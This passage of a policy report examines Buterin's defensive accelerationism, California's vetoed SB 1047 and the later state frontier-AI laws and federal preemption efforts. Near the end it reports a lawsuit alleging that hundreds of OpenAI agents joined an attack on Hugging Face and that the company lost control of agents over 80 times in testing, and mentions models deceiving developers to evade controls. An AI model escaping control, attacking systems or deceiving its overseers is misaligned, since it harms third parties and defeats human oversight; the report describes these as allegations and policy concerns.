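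Buterin puts more hope in formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Unlike a repair, which closes one security hole, a proof can rule out a whole class of them, including holes that no attacker has found yet. AI makes such proofs much easier to write. If this continues, AI may favour attackers for some years, while old software remains in use, and then favour defenders. However, a proof does not protect against flaws in the specification or an employee who hands over a password.

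Defence in one area also can't always make up for weakness in another. Buterin has argued that it can, pointing out that armies survived the invention of cannons although castles did not. But even the most secure computers would not stop an engineered biological virus.

### Whether defence can keep up

Buterin's own account of AI growth poses the biggest problem for defensive accelerationism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation connected with effective altruism, he pointed out that if every AI system grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

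For example, suppose two systems each improve at a rate proportional to the square of their ability, and one starts 10% ahead. When the second is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the first is 11 times as capable as the second. With exponential growth, the first would still be only 10% ahead. A world full of defensive tools might hold off an attacker slightly stronger than the defenders, but probably not one that is 11 times as strong and still increasing its lead.

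Those who favour a pause have a related objection. Buterin observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one solves, citing smog and the ozone layer. In both cases people lived with the harm for years while they worked on the solution, but they might not get that chance with a superintelligence. The ozone example also supports the case for a pause, because the agreement that saved the ozone layer phased out the chemicals that were destroying it.

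In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, admires Buterin's essay and shares his unease about slowing technology, but writes that humans are "actually quite good at deciding to give up dangerous technologies", even very profitable ones. He mentions asbestos, DDT and ozone-destroying chemicals. If he is right, Buterin was too pessimistic about restraint. However, most of these products had a substitute that did the same job, and nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy the companies trying to build it.

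### Open models and the 2026 essay

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin applies his principle to the companies. He criticises Scott Alexander's plan for safety-minded companies to race ahead, using a distinction from one of Alexander's old essays. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric ones, such as logical argument, work better for those who are right. Buterin argues that racing to build the strongest AI is symmetric, because any company can do it while believing itself to be the responsible one. Alexander replied, in a passage that Pace quotes, that nobody should ask the better side to disarm alone after negotiations have failed.

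EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes Buterin's alternative, in which defensive AI tools would be widely available so that no organisation had a decisive advantage. The weights of a powerful model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could be split between several countries in a "transparent sandbox", so that no organisation held them all. He also sympathises with companies, many of them Chinese, that let anyone download their weights. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he thinks publishing weights reduces the closed companies' advantage and gives more people access to defensive tools.

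Releasing a model's weights openly gives attackers access too. A company can withdraw a service that criminals are abusing, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and users can train the safeguards out of the model. Mowshowitz thinks some of AI's unexpected new abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models lacked a large lead. The cryptographic discoveries support this, since the companies could keep their methods private only because nobody else had a model that could easily repeat the work.

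Buterin can answer that a lead may pass to someone worse, or that the leader may become the danger. He has also seen how hard it is to keep power spread out. Ethereum's community worked for years to keep any single program from running most of its network, and reduced the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45%. He concluded that markets don't prevent such concentration automatically, and that a balance between many superintelligent AIs would be unstable.

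Published weights also weaken his own emergency pause. The pause would stop data centres but not consumer computers, so people could keep running some dangerous models at home if developers had already published the weights. Splitting a model's weights between countries avoids this problem, so the sandbox fits the 2025 proposal better than open publication does.

### Who pays for defence

Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, including people who paid nothing for it. Economists call such things public goods, and markets supply too little of them because the seller can't charge everyone who benefits. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, and that the 2023 essay leaves open how markets would have to change. He mentions a price on carbon as one example.

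Buterin's later answer combines liability, which makes insecurity expensive, with new ways of distributing money. One is quadratic funding, which he helped to develop. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a central fund pays the difference between that total and the donations themselves. A hundred people who give $1 each earn their project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 earns it $100. The formula rewards wide support, but it can favor popular projects over software that nobody sees.

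In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, human jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the scheme gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. Buterin thinks people are bad at judging large totals. In one study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

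These schemes also answer an objection that follows from Beff's defence of markets, that any official will choose defensive technologies badly. Quadratic funding leaves the choice to thousands of donors. Someone still has to fill the central fund, and so far that has mostly been people who made money in cryptocurrency. Better defensive technology may be "close to a free lunch", as Clifford calls it, for society as a whole, but a company that makes air filters for railway stations still has to find buyers.

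## California's SB 1047

One of the thresholds that Buterin considered out of date came from SB 1047, a California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent those dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

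AI safety experts and some of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capitalists fought over the bill for months. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is", Wiener told Fortune (2024) that summer. He and his colleagues rewrote the bill several times, so a criticism of one draft may not apply to the next.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Salaries and data did not count towards the cost. The developer had to calculate it using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips could not avoid coverage by citing its lower costs.

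The cost of a training run of 10^26 operations depends on the speed and price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. It performs 1.44×10^18 operations in an hour, so the run needs about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly three months on 30,000 chips. That costs about $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill covers the model. If the rental price halves, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill does not cover the model.

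| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest training run covered |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 operations |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 operations |

Once the price drops below $1.44, the dollar test alone determines which models the bill covers. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones.

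The dollar test protects small firms, because a developer has to spend $100 million on computing for a single model before any duties apply, however cheap computing becomes. But it also exempts dangerous models that cost less than that, so a model as capable as one covered in 2024 could be exempt a few years later without being any safer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, noted that legislators might have to change the dollar figure if 10^26 operations became cheaper and models of that size proved dangerous. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

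A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, took on a developer's duties for the new version. At $2 per chip-hour, that much fine-tuning would cost about $42 million.

### Critical harm and the developer's duties

The bill was concerned with "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

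- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

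Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the last item on the list was vague. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that item, but they kept it.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

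Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model, or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance.

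Reasonable care is a familiar standard in American law and means roughly the care that a sensible person would take in the same situation. A court deciding whether a developer had met this standard would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. A developer could therefore have met the standard even if something went wrong.

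Developers would have had further duties after releasing a model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement for the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. The bill also prohibited them from preventing or punishing employees' reports to the state about violations or dangerous models, and required them to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

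The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million model in the example, this comes to about $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to order a developer to stop an activity before it caused harm.

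The bill would also have covered companies that rented out large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record who the customer was, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines.

### What the amendments removed

Wiener made the largest set of changes in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. These were the most important:

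| Subject | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Annual statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a board to approve its rules |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | A compute threshold only | Also a cost above $10 million |
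| Test plans | Specific tests named before training | Tests recorded before release |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No such duty |

Some amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version had required them to send only to the state. They also made the rules for auditors binding.

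Earlier drafts differed even more from the final text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March 2024 draft, which set no minimum training cost for a model to be covered. That draft also covered models trained with less computing power if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations. It would have barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, unless they could show in advance that the model had no hazardous capability. The final text dropped this provision, which was the closest the bill ever came to halting AI development.

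### The startup claim

Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, wrote a letter opposing the bill, and over 140 AI companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Their fear had some basis in the March draft, which set no minimum training cost for covered models, so a small company could eventually have trained one cheaply.

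By early June the bill had its $100 million test, but the objection continued. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in August that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million to train their models. But a company that raises $100 million rarely spends all of it on computing for one model, so the objection held for only a few exceptionally rich startups.

The firm also made two mistakes about fine-tuning. It wrote that three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, but that figure applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. It also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the duties applied only to developers, and a startup did not become a developer by making small changes to someone else's model.

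One of its complaints was sound at the time, because the fine-tuning rule had no dollar minimum and the new regulator could have lowered the compute threshold until the rule covered small companies. The August amendments fixed this by adding a $10 million minimum that the regulator could not change.

SB 1047 could still have hurt startups indirectly if it had made other companies more reluctant to release the models that many startups build their products on.

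### The prison claim

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) called this categorically false, because perjury requires knowingly lying, not just making a mistaken prediction in good faith.

Wiener was right about every draft, but the bill did contain a perjury clause until August. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) put the claim more carefully, saying that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to prison. The firm added in its letter that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger. That would have made the statements longer and less useful. The claim lost its basis when the perjury clause was removed, although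 existing laws against giving the state false documents still applied.

Wiener also wrote incorrectly in his letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill's text at the time allowed penalties without any harm, and even the final version allowed them for an imminent threat.

### The open-weight claim

Developers can't control copies of a model once they publish its weights, so critics said two of the bill's requirements were impossible to meet.

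SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a capability known as a "kill switch". In the April 2024 draft, a full shutdown meant stopping all copies of a model on any computer in the possession of "a person", which could have included strangers who had downloaded it. The June draft covered altered or copied versions only if the developer controlled them, but did not clearly apply the same limit to the original model. The final text applied it to both. The claim that the bill would have required a switch inside every downloaded model was therefore reasonable in April and arguable in July, but false by the end of August.

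In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accuses Andreessen Horowitz of a second false claim, that developers had to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm. Lovely replies that the bill only ever asked for "reasonable assurance". That is mostly right, but the April draft required a developer who wanted to escape most of its duties to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a dangerous capability, which was a stricter standard but still less than proof.

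The objection about liability for altered models was much better. A company might release a safe model, and a stranger might then fine-tune it, or train it further, on data about biological weapons. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples were enough for fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour noticeably. The committee estimated this at about 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. A leaked figure for GPT-4's original training was 13 trillion, 65 million times as many. Yet a developer remained responsible for altered versions until someone else used nearly a third as much computing power as the smallest covered training run, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible".

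The August amendments helped by requiring only reasonable care, and by making clear that a developer was responsible only if its model had materially enabled the harm. But they also made it unclear whether a developer was responsible for copies of its model that were fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The final text listed the altered models for which the original developer was responsible, and included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone had made dangerous with $1 million of fine-tuning. Legislators probably did not intend this, since Calvin describes the $10 million minimum as protection for people who fine-tune models, and the original developer's tests had to consider fine-tuning of any size. A court would have had to resolve the question, perhaps after a disaster.

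The bill did not ban open release, but it would have made releasing the largest models legally riskier. Developers might have responded by testing their models better or by keeping the weights private. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, expected them to keep the weights private. In a letter of August 2024, she noted that a federal agency had just advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them. A safety advocate could accept that the bill would have burdened open release and still defend it, on the grounds that a developer should keep a model's weights private if it can't show that the model will stay reasonably safe in strangers' hands.

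### The claim that firms would leave

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Lofgren, argued that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. He added that the same prediction about the state's data privacy law had not come true.

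But no such rule appeared in the bill. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the text did not require a developer to have any connection with California, and the final version didn't either. The firm argued both that the bill unlawfully burdened business in other states and that courts would presume it did not apply there, so developers could escape it by moving out of California. These arguments are hard to reconcile, but lawyers often argue in the alternative, and either one might have succeeded in court.

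Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can check the prediction that companies would move their offices. The best evidence its supporters offered was Meta's decision not to release a new model in the European Union because of the rules there. That decision gives reason to fear that companies might withhold products from Californians, but it does not show that they would relocate.

### Who took which side

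The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, while Economic Security California Action had a broader complaint about large technology companies. In the latter group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, accused these companies of putting "profits over the public interest". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two leading AI researchers, also endorsed the bill, according to Wiener. He argued that it mostly put into law a promise the largest developers had already made to the White House to test their models.

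ThePrint reported that Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, and OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. Business groups agreed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Several senior Democrats also opposed the bill, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

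Lofgren made the most substantial argument for waiting. She wrote that the science of AI safety was at an early stage, so the bill would hold companies liable under tests and standards that did not yet exist. She also wanted legislators to deal first with harms that were already visible, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that California was considering separate bills on those subjects, and that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

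Anthropic took Lofgren's point about immature science seriously but did not conclude that California should wait. In July 2024, it declined to support the bill unless legislators changed it (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted every developer of a $100 million model to publish a safety plan, without the state deciding what the plan should contain. Anthropic's own plan was less than a year old, and its first use had revealed many ambiguities. The company proposed that the state punish developers for lying about their plans, and otherwise hold them liable only if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

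The letter also explained why an AI developer should be held responsible for other people's crimes when a laptop manufacturer is not. The manufacturer can't build a laptop that refuses to help a terrorist, but a developer can at least try to train a model to refuse.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and rejected others, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents and the removal of the duties on cloud companies. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had "underrated" the harm of unnecessary rules until very late. It warned that few things could damage the field more than preventing catastrophes becoming associated with illogical regulation.

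The bill would have applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so commercial interest alone does not explain why they disagreed about it. The coalition in favour does not look like a movement against technology either. The bill even included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups more access to AI. Opinion changed most sharply in the state senate, which passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May and the final one by 30 to 9, even though amendments had made the bill milder.

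### Should training compute trigger a law?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is certainty. A developer knows before training whether it applies, a regulator can check this against records of chips and electricity, and companies far below the threshold know they are exempt without paying for tests or lawyers. Wiener also argued that 10^26 was a sensible threshold in 2024. No publicly released model had reached it, and developers had already tested existing models for the most dangerous abilities. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number.

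The main disadvantage is that compute does not itself make a model dangerous. A small model trained on biological data might be more useful for making a weapon than a huge one that writes advertisements. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. DeepSeek's cheap model, which worried Buterin, would have fallen far below the $100 million threshold.

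Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to American export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison works less well against SB 1047 than against a law with only a compute threshold, because SB 1047 also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have tended to cover too little rather than too much. The dollar test also limited the regulatory ratchet, since after a scare the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold as far as it liked without reaching models that cost less than $100 million.

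Under SB 1047, a model's size determined whether its developer had to run tests, and the results determined what the developer had to do next. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) complained that the bill equated size with risk, which is not quite accurate. The developer of a harmless large model could have released it after an assessment and some paperwork. Compute is a reasonable filter for this purpose because wrongly including a model imposes only a modest burden. It would be a much worse basis for a ban, which would block every harmless model above the threshold. Proposals for a worldwide limit on computing power face this problem.

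However, a filter does nothing about the dangerous models it misses. A legislature could lower the thresholds, which would burden more companies, or add a second trigger for small models with worrying abilities. But someone would have to find those small models, and the developers most likely to build one carelessly are also the least likely to test it.

### How close it came to a halt

On the five questions used to assess every measure in this report, the final bill was much closer to a building code than to a ban on building. In 2024 it would have covered few models, if any. Whether a developer had to test a model depended on the size and cost of the training run, but the bill prohibited release only if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have ended as soon as the developer reduced the risk enough, though the bill had no expiry date.

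Enforcement would have relied on auditors, civil suits and checks by cloud companies, and no developer would have needed a licence. As side effects, the bill would have reduced privacy for some cloud customers and might have left the public with fewer open models. An accelerationist could reasonably have opposed it for those reasons, or because the term "unreasonable risk" gave courts too much discretion. But it would have been wrong to call the bill a halt, because even a developer that failed every test could have continued to train and study its model.

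### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. He argued that it covered too few models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so, and regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also argued that it burdened too many uses, since it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted the law to consider whether people were using AI in high-risk settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data.

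Newsom's first reason is a good one, because the price of 10^26 operations is falling. But it is a better argument for adding rules for dangerous small models than for having no rules for large ones, since a law that misses some dangers can still reduce others. Newsom also asked for a framework that could keep pace with the technology, but didn't mention that the bill provided for annual updates to the compute threshold.

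Newsom's second reason fits ordinary AI harms better than catastrophic ones. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the danger comes from that use, and a lending rule can address it. But someone who wants to make a virus will not identify themselves as a high-risk user, and can use the same model that others use to write emails. The danger then depends on what the model can do and who has access to it, which is why SB 1047 placed its duties on the model's developer rather than its users. Newsom was right that the bill would have required developers to test even models sold only for harmless purposes, but they would have tested each model as a whole rather than separately for each function.

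The two reasons are also in tension, because a law that covered small models would burden many more companies, including the startups that critics wanted to protect. The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint in August, calling the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", but unlike Newsom it opposed state regulation of this kind altogether. Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

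Newsom warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, but his main complaint was that the bill regulated the wrong things. Fully addressing that complaint could have produced a broader law. His objection was therefore very different from the charge of stasis, which holds that the bill would have restrained too much technology and calls for a narrower law or none. He went on to convene academics and industry experts to recommend a different approach. Anthropic (2025) cited both that group's work and the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, in September 2025.

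## The state laws that followed SB 1047

SB 53 was the first American law specifically for frontier AI. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic design and take effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul signed the lighter text of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

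Wiener also wrote SB 53, this time drawing on the recommendations of the experts Newsom had convened. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor", but the state senate was hardly more united behind it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final vote of 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
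|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
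| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties for cloud companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

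All three states kept the compute threshold, the published safety plan and the duty to report serious incidents, with a 24-hour deadline if someone is in imminent danger. They dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the duties on cloud companies. California also kept the plan for a public computing cluster.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills. Critics of SB 1047 can take some credit for that. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

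These laws set far smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The laws therefore depend mostly on publicity and on employees who report what they see.

The three laws are even further from a halt than SB 1047 was, judged by the five questions this report applies to every measure. They cover a handful of companies. Training a large model triggers duties to publish and report, but no duty to stop. The laws have no expiry date, and the states enforce them with civil suits. Their side effect is some paperwork for models that turn out to be harmless.

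Outsiders can't be sure which companies the laws cover. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's database listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers publish few details about their training.

### Eleven months of SB 53

Experience with SB 53 can test the broad claim that any state safety law of this kind would drive companies away or slow American AI, but not most of the specific predictions about SB 1047, such as prison for careless paperwork, because those concerned provisions that SB 53 lacks.

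Neither effect was obvious by the end of 2026. Many of the leading developers were still in California. Progress was also rapid. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was skilled at finding security flaws, and by December the cryptographic discoveries had followed.

But this shows only that a light law did not stop progress. SB 53 required little that the largest developers had not already promised. Twenty companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included publishing safety frameworks. A law that mostly repeats existing promises should have little effect on the speed of research, so it is very weak evidence of how research would fare under a law that required outside approval before each release.

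Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without SB 53, and there is no good comparison group because all the leading American developers do business in California. A researcher could try comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue line, but too few companies train frontier models for that to work.

Other events also make any effect on investment or releases hard to isolate. The most visible restrictions on models in 2026 were federal. CSIS reports that in June the federal government used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models for people who were not US citizens. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November midterm elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) connects the fall with the new Congress. If the paper is right, investors were reacting to possible federal action.

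Compliance costs are hard to isolate too, because the same staff may write documents for California, the European Union and their own managers. Even a hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would be only 2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties.

The safety benefits are also hard to measure. As a rough starting point, a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Published frameworks should make it easier to see whether that number rises, but a company that publishes a good plan may still follow it badly.

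Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so the public can't yet count them. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The numbers may be low even if companies obey the law, because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

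### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how much California could learn from a developer. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November.

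The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, withheld information from investigators, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

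The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. An accelerationist could reasonably take this as evidence that ordinary law can deal with reckless AI companies. However, the state sued after the attack and says it still can't get a full list of incidents. If the state's account is accurate, the case also shows a weakness in any law based on self-reporting, since a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

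In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### From disclosure to audits to testing

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their precautions. The Illinois law adds a yearly check by an independent auditor. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes this change as a move from transparency to verification. By September 2026, senators were discussing giving the federal government the power to block releases.

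The Senate talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test them, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. The senators had not published the bill's text.

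A critic can fairly call this a regulatory ratchet. In a single year, the discussion moved from having developers publish a plan to letting them release a model only if the government doesn't object. None of the three state laws expires. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train, though only at companies that had spent $100 million on computing for their models in the previous year.

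The record looks less like a ratchet if it starts in 2024. SB 1047 included audits and a ban on risky releases, so legislators had considered a stricter law before they passed the lighter ones. Early versions of the RAISE Act and a July 2025 draft of SB 53 also included audit or evaluation requirements, which legislators removed. New York also cut the RAISE Act's fines but tightened other parts of the law, lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and adding the risk that a developer loses control of a model.

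Illinois legislators passed the audit requirement in May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which also complicates the idea that each scare produces a new rule. The bill had sponsors from both parties. The states have not extended the heavier duties to ordinary software companies, although a fixed revenue threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows.

Legislators may instead have been responding to new evidence of danger. The best support for this reading comes from the Trump administration, which had spent 2025 trying to remove AI rules. After Mythos proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered requiring some models to go through a government process before release. In June 2026 it settled for a voluntary process. Officials who dislike regulation don't usually look for excuses to add more, so their change of attitude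 suggests the evidence had become hard to dismiss.

Both explanations could be true, since a ratchet can start with a real danger. Only a period of reassuring evidence would distinguish them, because rules that respond to evidence should then loosen, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did, while a ratchet would keep them in place. AI laws have not yet been through such a period, because most of the evidence since April 2026 has been alarming.

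SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. This prevents an agency from quietly extending or relaxing the law.

So far the state laws look more like cautious responses than like regulation that only tightens. The Senate draft is more worrying, because officials deciding on releases would have the same incentive that nuclear regulators had to be too cautious. The right to go to court would help a company with a strong case, but a lawsuit could easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

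### The push for federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws have been trying to override them since before Newsom signed SB 53. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The administration then recommended, in its AI Action Plan that July, limiting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

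In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed to persuade judges to block such laws or Congress to override them.

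Members of Congress tried again in 2026, and they offered more federal regulation in exchange each time.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No state AI regulation for ten years | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | No laws on developing AI models for three years | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | One national standard | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports |
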